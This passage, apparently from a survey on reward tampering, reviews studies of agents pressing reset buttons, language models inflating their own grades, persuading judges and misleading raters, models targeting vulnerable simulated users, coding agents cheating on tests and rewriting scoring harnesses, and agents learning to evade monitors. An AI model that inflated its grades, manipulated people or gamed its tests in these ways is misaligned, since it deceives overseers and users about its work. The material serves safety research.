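| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No button | 20 | 0.0% | 0.90 |

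With a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button, agents solved the task again in all 20 seeds, though they learned more slowly than without a button. In seven seeds, they kept pressing at least once per episode. Metoyer had predicted that agents would solve the task in only three seeds and keep pressing in 17.

The ceiling makes it easier to choose a penalty for pressing the button. The satiation reward can never total more than 0.75, so with a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent that presses eight times loses more than it can gain. Agents that faced no penalty pressed about 39 times per episode, which would have lost them 3.9 points at 0.1 per press. With a penalty of 0.01, agents pressed about 27 times and lost only 0.27.

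The jump in success came somewhere between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press, and Metoyer tested no values in between. In the small world, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of 0.0114, which is also in this range. But at 0.01 the best policy would press once and reach the goal, while most of the trained agents pressed throughout long episodes and failed. The simulator also penalized every press, whereas a monitor for coding agents can miss some violations, which lowers the average penalty.

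### What the learner did

The agents in DoorKey pressed the button less often than a random policy at the slower growth rate and more often, though not constantly, at the faster one. A policy that chose among the seven actions at random would press it on 14.3 per cent of steps. Otherwise the agents behaved almost randomly. The median entropy of their policies, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices, ranged from 1.84 to 1.94, compared with 1.946 for a fully random policy. They picked up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

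This was enough to collect nearly all the satiation reward. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they earned 93 to 96 per cent of the ceiling. Their total return was still less than half that of the best solutions, so they did badly even by the observed reward they were trained on.

Most of the agents met the goal by chance and never learned to return to it. The training records contain few cases of an agent learning the task and then giving it up for the button. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only seven had achieved a success rate of 10 per cent and then lost at least half of it. Metoyer had predicted at least 16 such cases.

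Metoyer offers a different, untested explanation. Even a nearly random policy presses the button often enough to keep the needs low, so it earns most of the maximum satiation reward from the start. The remaining satiation reward mainly teaches the agent when to press. These small, frequent rewards may then mask the rare task reward, especially when normalisation rescales each batch. The data cannot confirm normalisation's role, because without it the agents failed DoorKey even when trained on the task reward alone.

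The button also removes the guidance that the satiation reward was supposed to give. An average drive of 0.035, spread over three needs, puts each need at around 0.1, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.01 instead of 0.25. This can explain why the satiation reward stopped helping, but not why agents did worse than with the task reward alone, so the button must also interfere with learning from the task reward.

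PPO could also settle on unprofitable behaviour without the button. When the needs grew quickly, some DoorKey agents spent their episodes trying to pick up the key and drop it again. This kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and the agents lost between 1.27 and 1.54 points of satiation reward per episode. Metoyer suspected that the habit formed before the agents had found the goal, so he tested starting some of them in the goal room early in training. Ten of 20 still developed the habit, compared with nine of 20 without the change. In KeyCorridor the habit appeared early in training and then disappeared.

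A related failure occurs in language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid tasks, each with an observed reward and a hidden safety objective. Training widened the gap between the two because the models settled on strategies that already earned reward before they found safer ones. Prompting the models to explore and giving them a bonus for varied actions did not fix this. Unlike most of Metoyer's agents, which never settled on anything, these models started out competent and settled too early.

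Some researchers want to deliberately satisfy an AI system's desire for reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a reward-seeking system a guaranteed high reward unless developers catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Redwood acknowledges that such a system might "try less hard" and suggests testing for this. Metoyer's agents started with no skills, so they are weak evidence about a system that already knows how to do its job.

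### A reward found by search

Metoyer designed the satiation reward by hand, and a better design might have held up. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to look for one. Each candidate reward had four needs, linked to seeing new views, picking up objects, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. The search adjusted how much each need counted, how much an event relieved it and how fast it grew. It took 1,560 training runs, none of which included a reset button.

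With the reward selected for the main tests, all 20 seeds solved DoorKey, compared with eight using the task reward alone. When Metoyer retrained agents with a free reset button, only four of 20 solved it. The same telescoping argument gives this reward a ceiling of 0.64, and the agents with the button collected 0.637 per episode. The search could not have selected against this weakness because it never appeared in the search's training runs.

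This second experiment also removes two doubts about the first, because Metoyer put the plan in a public, timestamped repository before the search began and fixed faults in the program that detects events such as pick-ups. The experiment still used the same learning algorithm as the first, and the button test covered only DoorKey.

### Three different bounds

A limit on how much reward an AI system can gain by tampering is different from a limit on the damage the tampering does, though the two are easy to confuse. It is also different from a limit on the size of each reward.

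Limiting each reward achieves little if the agent can collect it repeatedly. In another test, Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every event. Each pick-up earned only about a quarter of a point, but all 20 agents learned to repeat it, making about 297 pick-ups per episode and collecting 77 points.

The satiation reward limits the total, which makes such repetition pointless. Under the same conditions as the fixed bonus (normalisation off and no button), no agent with the satiation reward got stuck in a pick-up loop.

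But a limit on the total does not by itself limit the loss of true performance. Write r for an agent's total task reward, s for its total satiation reward and o for their sum, which is what the agent observes. Let a be the trained agent and b the best policy that solves the task. Then

*r(b) − r(a) = [o(b) − o(a)] + [s(a) − s(b)].*

The left-hand side is the true loss. The first bracket is the observed reward that the agent fails to earn, and the second is the extra satiation reward that it gets by neglecting the task. The ceiling keeps the second bracket small as long as b also collects most of the satiation reward. For a perfect maximiser, the first bracket is never positive, so the ceiling limits the true loss. For Metoyer's DoorKey agents, the first bracket was at least 0.74, which was most of the loss.

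To bound the true loss, a designer therefore needs both a ceiling on tampering and a guarantee that the learner gets close to the highest observed reward. Regret theorems for bandit problems provide this guarantee in simple settings, but PPO has no such guarantee.

### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, a theoretical agent design from 2026, discourages tampering by making the agent believe it could suffer a large loss, rather than by capping its possible gain. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that it is in an environment where rewards can be as low as −L, for some large L. An agent that has been doing well therefore sees a large risk in trying something new.

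The agent is Bayesian and normally follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. At random times, less and less often, it hands control to a mentor, a policy that the designer trusts, to learn from it. It also hands over control whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to some action leading to a reward of −L forever. The value of that action is then at most 1 − p(L + 1), which falls to −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to bring in a mentor.

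The performance theorem assumes that the true environment never gives a negative reward and that the agent initially assigned that environment some probability w > 0. At each step, it compares how well the agent does with how well the best of the mentors it consults often enough would do by taking over from the same situation. The sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3) log T, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. Because each comparison starts from the agent's current situation, it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already destroyed.

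A companion result limits how often low expected values bring in a mentor. The expected number of such steps is at most

*L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).*

With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this is about 14 million steps, however long the agent runs.

The safety theorem needs a stronger assumption, that the agent's beliefs cover every environment a computer program could simulate and give shorter programs higher probability. It applies to any event that a program can recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own policy never causes the event before a mentor has done so.

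The proof uses the fact that a short program can also describe an environment in which the event brings a reward of −L from then on. The agent cannot rule this environment out until the event has happened. The environment's probability is roughly 2^(−K), so if L is large enough, the expected loss outweighs anything the agent could gain.

Pressing a reset button is an event with a short description, so the theorem applies however much reward the button gives. The theorem would not cover tampering that leaves no recognisable trace in the agent's record, and it relies on the mentors never pressing the button. If they do, the agent may eventually press it under its own policy too, after a number of presses that grows with L.

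Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the L required to protect against it, and so doubles the bound on the number of steps under a mentor's control. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of at least 10³⁰, even before counting the unknown constant C. The agent also avoids beneficial actions that no mentor has tried. And it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

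Neither theorem bounds how far the reward can be corrupted, and the one about performance is stated in terms of the reward the agent observes. No computer can run the exact design, because it involves every possible program. A practical version would have to approximate the best policy with a trained system, which could fall as far short of that policy as Metoyer's agents did.

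## Language models that grade their own work

The satiation reward capped the total over an episode. When a language model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, each grade is capped, but the model can give itself the top grade every time. Developers already rely on models to judge their own output. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers to produce training data. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, examine what happens when the grade a model gives itself is also its reward. They call this kind of reward tampering wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

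### When controlling the score beats doing the task

In Africa and Ting's formal model, the agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the agent observes. An ordinary action changes the reward only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action changes the observation directly. They assume that

- the wireheading action always brings an expected reward of 1,
- no ordinary action brings an expected reward above some limit r, which is less than 1, and
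- the wireheading action is available in every state.

The best policy for observed reward is then to wirehead at every step. With discount factor γ, this earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any policy can earn. An agent that takes one ordinary action and then does as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is at least 1 − r less.

If r is 0.6 and γ is 0.99, an agent that wireheads at every step earns 100 points, while one that takes an honest step first earns at most 99.6. The minimum loss of 0.4 is the same for every γ, so making the agent short-sighted does not help. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions and is mainly useful for showing a designer which conditions to break.

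In the extreme case from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tampering once fixes every later reward at a constant. If the constant is above every legitimate reward, the best policy tampers as soon as it can. For example, if legitimate rewards never exceed 1, the constant is 2.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, tampering immediately earns 250 points, while waiting one step earns at most 1 + 0.99 × 250 = 248.5. The proposition requires the constant to be more than twice the largest legitimate reward, but only the part of the proof about catastrophic states needs the factor of two. A model that writes its own grade cannot exceed the top of the scale, here 1, so on each answer it gains at most 1 minus what honest work would have earned.

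### Paying a model its own grade

Africa and Ting tested two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The true score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

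| Arrangement | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | True score |
| Honest | Yes | True score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. Grade inflation under Selfgrade was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Under Honest, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks.

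The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions, so the difference between them comes from what set the reward. Selfgrade both rewards high grades and stops rewarding good answers. If the Honest models' summaries scored about 0.20, as under Control, their average grade was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 under Selfgrade. Higher grades would then account for about 0.22 of the difference in inflation, and worse summaries for the other 0.15.

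Under Selfgrade, Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. But training rewarded a correct answer only if it led to a higher grade, so Mistral may simply have kept its arithmetic skill because nothing in training discouraged it.

The 0.55 under Honest is harder to interpret. A good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so a fair grade can look inflated. The Honest models also had no incentive to grade accurately, because training reinforced the answer and the grade together whenever the true score was high, even if the grade was wrong.

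The models were small, and the only way to tamper was to write a high number. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't set the reward, for example to influence whether a developer deploys them.

### Mixing in an outside grade

A designer could make the reward a weighted average of the model's own grade and an outside grade:

*reward = (1 − w) × own grade + w × outside grade.*

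Suppose the model's honest work is worth 0.6 on average and the outside grader judges it correctly. An honest model then earns 0.6 for any weight w. If it does the same work but awards itself 1, it earns (1 − w) + 0.6w, so inflation gains it

*0.4 × (1 − w).*

The gain is 0.4 with no outside grade, 0.2 when the two grades have equal weight, and 0.04 when the outside grade's weight, w, is 0.9. It reaches zero only when the model's own grade has no weight.

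The outside grade also rewards the model for doing the work. A model that gives itself a grade of 1 and submits worthless work earns 1 − w, which is 0.6w less than it would earn by doing the work. If doing the work reduced its reward by 0.1, for example through a penalty on long answers, it would do the work only when w was above about 0.17. Without such a reduction, any positive w is enough for a model that perfectly maximises reward, because giving itself 1 on every answer doesn't change which answer earns most. But a self-grade that is always 1 gives no information about the quality of the answers.

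Some methods instead reward the model for grading accurately. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, describe one called RLCR, which subtracts from the reward the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a confidence of 1, so inflating the confidence to 1 lowers the expected reward by 0.16. The method must also reward correct answers, because otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

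Zhang, Shan and colleagues extend the idea to open-ended answers by rewarding a model for predicting an outside judge's scores. The predictions became more accurate on three benchmarks, and the answers improved slightly. This makes the model's own grade about as trustworthy as the judge's.

### Learning to persuade a judge

A model may also influence its score when it cannot write the grade itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. After each solution, they asked the same model whether the answer was correct and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, nearly as high as when they trained with the true answers.

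With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer on 10 per cent of the problems kept accuracy stable, and doing so on 1 per cent worked almost as well.

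This model had to find wording that made the judge agree, because it could not write down a high grade directly. Checking 1 per cent of the problems may have been enough to stop it from learning to do this, even though the formula for mixed grades suggests that so few checks would have very little effect.

Majority voting over a model's own answers has a similar weakness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a reward for whichever answer the model gives most often when asked the same question repeatedly. Training on this reward makes the model converge on the answer it already favoured, whether or not it is correct.

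### Outside graders that read the model's text

An obvious reply to Africa and Ting is to separate the grade from the reward, which eliminated the inflation on arithmetic and film reviews. In those tasks, a program could compare the answer with a known one. Many tasks have no known answer, so the outside grader has to read what the model wrote, and the text becomes part of the feedback channel. Persuasive wording in an answer raises only that answer's score, and decoupled approval cannot cancel this kind of corruption.

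Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can diverge from their actual correctness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, to keep its accuracy low. Training raised the share of accepted answers from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent.

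The gap between these shares has a simple limit. If A is the share of correct answers, the judge accepts too many answers only by accepting wrong ones, so

*share accepted − share correct ≤ 1 − A.*

The measured gap was 0.735, close to the limit of about 0.79. For a model that could write out its reasoning and initially answered 84 per cent correctly, the limit was 0.16 and the gap was 0.086. A model can still fool its judge within this limit, but an accurate model has less to gain by doing so. The limit on what a self-grading model can gain per answer has the same form, since it is 1 minus what honest work would have earned.

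Other judges also accepted the new errors more often, although the model had never trained against them:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Three judges, all must agree | 44% | 55% |

The panel in the last row consists of the first three judges. When Zhou used its verdict as the training reward, the panel came to accept 73 per cent of wrong answers. Redundant thermometers helped when an attacker could reach only some of them, but here every judge reads the same text. But the gap widened in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge.

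### Making the judge answer first

The judge still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before deciding. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, which remained visible throughout. This cut the figure to 1.2 per cent.

This can work because the judge's rate of false acceptance can be bounded. Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging, and it accepts only an exact match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance is at most its own error rate, which was about 7 per cent for these problems. The bound holds however persuasive the text is, because the text doesn't affect the judge's answer. If such a judge accepts wrong answers more often than its own error rate, its own answers must have depended on the text.

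To guarantee this independence, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer. When Zhou used the judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

Having a judge commit to its own solution before grading helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming problems, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. The method also needs a final answer that can be checked by exact match, so it doesn't apply directly to summaries, where Africa and Ting found the most inflation.

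The same problem has occurred in larger systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what an agent will observe next. The model learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The developers then based part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not affect.

### Human raters

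People who rate answers are also part of the feedback channel. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of model outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

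The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, but the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters played no part in the training, so the model had learned to satisfy an automatic substitute for them in ways that also persuaded people. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled raters far less often.

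The study measures human judgement carefully, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports major bugs that made its training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original figures are therefore better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can teach a model than of what ordinary training does. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

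A rating can also come from someone the model has been talking to. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often the tactics would work on real people.

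### From gaming a reward to seeking it

In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that learns to exploit easy rewards will go on to tamper with its own reward function. They trained language models on a series of tasks whose rewards were increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training to be harmless eliminated it. The series of tasks was artificial, so the result shows that the behaviour can spread this way, not that it does in ordinary training.

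Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested ordinary training more directly. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, all without safety training, to see whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards or just repeats habits that happened to score well.

They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

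| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed would score well. The documents mentioned honesty so often that they may also have made both copies more honest, but that wouldn't explain why the gap widened.

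Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Contrasting documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

Following a grader's preferences is not tampering, and the promise task gave the models no way to change their scores. But separating the grade from the reward helps less if a model tries to please whatever it believes is grading it. Such a model may inflate the grades it gives or slant its text even when this earns no reward.

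## Coding agents that can reach the tests that score them

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, usually to write or repair a program. Automated tests then run the program and set the agent's score. If the agent can change the tests, or the file that stores their result, it can turn any failure into a pass with a single edit.

A designer can't list every such edit in advance, but can put the scoring process out of the agent's reach. Suppose the agent can affect its score only through the files it submits, and a program it can't alter scores them. The only possible errors are then the mistakes this program makes on some set of files. The admissible set is fixed again, although the agent can still search for the files that produce the largest mistake.

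### The route from the agent's files to the score

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, present a system that checks whether a test environment really confines an agent in this way. It treats a run as a sequence of six phases:

1. The test system sets up the environment.
2. The agent works on the task.
3. The agent hands over its files.
4. A scoring program evaluates them.
5. The test system collects the score.
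6. It releases logs and feedback, which may reach later runs.

Material the agent controls should enter the scoring process only in phase 3. BenchShield checks six properties of the route this material takes and records a seventh as a question for a reviewer.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent cannot change anything that belongs to the scoring process |
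| Handoff | Only files declared in advance reach the scoring program |
| Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted scoring program |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or garbled output never counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Nothing protected leaks out, and nothing carries over into the next run |
| Semantic adequacy | A pass means that the agent did the intended task |

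None of these guarantees the others. For example, the hidden tests may be secret while the agent can still overwrite the scoring program.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six properties as a small formal model and used a program to search all of its states. In a safe configuration, no sequence of events may break a property, and at least one way to pass honestly must remain. Otherwise, a system that rejected everything would count as safe. The certificate covers only the model, so BenchShield must also collect evidence that the files, permissions and transfers in a real run match it. BenchShield assumes that the operating system and the software that isolates the agent enforce the restrictions they report.

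Before any agent runs, BenchShield marks everything the agent could control and everything it must not see, then follows these marks through each permitted operation. If a mark can reach a forbidden place, the task has a weakness. A second check uses records from the host computer to establish whether a particular agent used that weakness. A warning about the task should not count against an agent that solved it honestly.

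### Two false passes with an isolated scoring program

In two of the runs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the agent got full marks although the scoring program ran in a separate environment.

The first task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent's submission included a setting that changed how strictly the computer checked the proof. The agent hadn't modified the scoring program, which rebuilt everything from scratch as its designers intended. But the program took part of its configuration from the agent's files, so it accepted an invalid proof. A designer can prevent this kind of failure by fixing the configuration outside the submission, and the first six properties then cover this route.

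The second task was to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. The agent obtained the hidden answers from a public source and submitted a grouping based on them. Its file had the right name, format and contents, and passed all ten tests. Another agent built a real solution from the records and got the same score. No one could reliably tell the two submissions apart by examining the files, because the difference was in where the answers came from.

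Isolation therefore fixes the admissible set but does not necessarily make it small. If the task is worth 1 point and copying the answers is worth nothing, the second agent's score was a full point too high, as large an error as if it had rewritten the score itself. To judge this run, a person or another model had to recognise what the agent had downloaded.

### How much isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues examined 178 tasks on which agents had cheated and worked out which routes each of six common safeguards would have closed on its own.

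| Safeguard | Tasks it would have protected |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the scoring program | 82–95% of those exposed on each of the first four properties |
| Hiding the scoring files until the agent has finished | Most of the same benefit for observation |
| Making task files read-only | About a third of those exposed on authority |
| Running the agent with limited user rights | About half of those exposed on observation or authority |
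| Restricting low-level system operations | About 2% |
| Blocking network access | About 2% |

No safeguard helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the scoring program interprets a result, not on who can reach the program. The other figures count only routes that agents had already used. An agent that loses one route may look for another, so these figures may overstate how much cheating each safeguard would prevent.

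### What BenchShield detects

For their tests, Zheng and colleagues drew 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had people label them. The labellers found cheating in 314, or 69 per cent, but this isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the collection includes runs in which someone had prompted the cheating. The typical first attempt to cheat came 60 per cent of the way through a run, after much legitimate work.

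They compared BenchShield with BenchJack, a scanner built around eight recurring flaws in benchmarks (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). From the task files alone, BenchShield found the complete route behind 77 to 100 per cent of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark, while BenchJack found 23 to 94 per cent. These figures combine five attempts by each system. On average, BenchShield found 66 to 95 per cent in a single attempt.

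The check on actual runs gave these results:

| Kind of run | No problem found | Weakness present but unused | Agent cheated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, task with a weakness | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The verdict was correct for 121 of the 126 runs that received one (96 per cent). A language model that read only the agent's transcript was right 36 per cent of the time, so most of the useful evidence came from the host computer.

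BenchShield certified none of the 60 cheating runs as clean, but with a sample this size, the true rate of false certificates could still be as high as about 5 per cent. The cheating runs were replays of known exploits, so none of the agents was trying to evade BenchShield.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

Some agents are meant to change the code that tests them. A self-improving agent rewrites its scaffolding, or harness, which is the code that surrounds the language model, supplies its tools, runs its tests and records its results. In each round, the system proposes a change, tries the new version and decides whether to keep it.

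Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify bad changes in two ways. The first label gives the operation that went wrong: running a version, evaluating it, selecting which version to keep, recording the results, or passing material on to later rounds. The second gives the condition that the change broke:

- A measurement must measure what it claims to.
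- A record must match what happened.
- Calculations and decisions must follow the required procedure.
- Actions must stay within their permissions.
- Protected files must stay intact.
- Results must have the correct source attached.
- Nothing required may be missing.

In the main illustration, two lines in a mostly harmless code change replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the system saves it. This is a recording failure, because the saved score does not match the measured one.

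To find such changes automatically, they first tested several language models as auditors. They inserted pairs of edits, one bad and one harmless, into real code changes. The two edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose. The auditor they chose, GPT 5.6 Luna, found 75 per cent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the harmless ones. They then ran it on published records from five systems. Four search for better agents, and the fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and changes its workspace but not its own scaffolding.

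| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings still present in the final best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

A language model produced these findings, and people checked only a sample. If each harmless edit had a 6.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, a change containing ten of them would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits are probably easier to judge than the ones designed to resemble tampering, but the high rates still need more human checking. The definition is also broad. Half the findings in HyperAgents were breaches of procedure, which did not necessarily raise a score.

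In the records from HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds, because each new version inherits code from an earlier one. A change that inflates a version's recorded score also makes the system more likely to keep that version.

A limit on how much corruption each round can add is therefore much weaker than it appears. Suppose each change can add at most 0.01 to the error in the recorded accuracy. If every round starts from clean scoring code, the total error over 80 rounds is at most 0.8. If each version inherits the earlier errors, the error in the last round alone can reach 0.8, and the total can reach 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 80) = 32.4. This total grows with the square of the number of rounds, but a corruption budget is useful only if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The designer could restore the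 smaller bound by reloading the scoring code from a protected copy before each round.

### A scanner that reported its own failures

The labels used by Wang, Zhang and Shao don't depend on whether anyone intended to cheat. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes corruption without intent to cheat in a program that tests websites for security flaws. When the program puts too much pressure on a site, its rate limiter blocks requests and answers them itself, with the same error code that an overloaded site would send.

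A learner that treats this reply as a site failure gets a low score for testing the site. It then learns to avoid the pages the limiter protects, which may be worth testing. The learner's own requests trigger the limiter, so the error depends on its actions, but here the corruption lowers the score. This error can be hard to notice because the learner soon stops visiting the pages that would reveal it.

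The false signal comes from the designer's trusted code, so isolating the scoring process would not help. The remedy is to label these replies separately and ignore them when scoring. Moutesidis built such a label into the design, but the software used in the main experiments did not pass it on to the part that chose the next action. The exported data contain no rate-limiter events, though Moutesidis notes that this does not prove none occurred.

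A bookkeeping error had a larger measured effect in the same project. Two versions of the program got stuck in the same way, repeatedly running a tool that always failed. One scored −8.1, but the other scored +44.4 because its tool left the web address blank in its records, which made each repeat look new. The version Moutesidis finally tested does not learn from reward, so false rewards cannot train it, but it still relies on labels for success and failure, which can also be wrong.

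### When an undetected violation pays

A designer who cannot close every route can add a monitor and penalise the violations it detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive this creates. Let g be the extra reward from a violation, p the probability that the monitor detects it and F the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

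*g > p × F.*

Suppose a violation gains 0.4 points and the penalty is 2 points. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 1 point, so the agent does better by following the rule. At 10 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.2 points, so the violation gains 0.2 points on balance. The break-even rate is 20 per cent. In the experiment with a penalty per button press, the simulator penalized every press, so the detection rate was 100 per cent.

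The designer can measure p before training, but training may then change it. Suppose an agent has two ways of breaking the rule, and the monitor catches one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The agent initially uses the first method in nine violations out of ten, so the monitor catches 82 per cent overall. The average penalty is 1.64 points, about four times the gain, and the designer concludes that violations don't pay. But the first method loses 1.4 points on average, while the second gains 0.2. Training therefore removes the first and reinforces the second, and p falls to 10 per cent. The designer sees fewer reports of violations and could mistake this for success.

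The detection rate, p, depends on the agent's behaviour, which is the same problem the other bounds have when the agent causes the corruption. A larger penalty helps only if p stays above some minimum. To deter a gain of 0.4, the penalty must be at least 4 when p is 10 per cent and 40 when p is 1 per cent. If the agent can find a violation that the monitor never detects, no penalty is large enough. Baum concludes that further training can make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor.

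### Penalties that hide cheating

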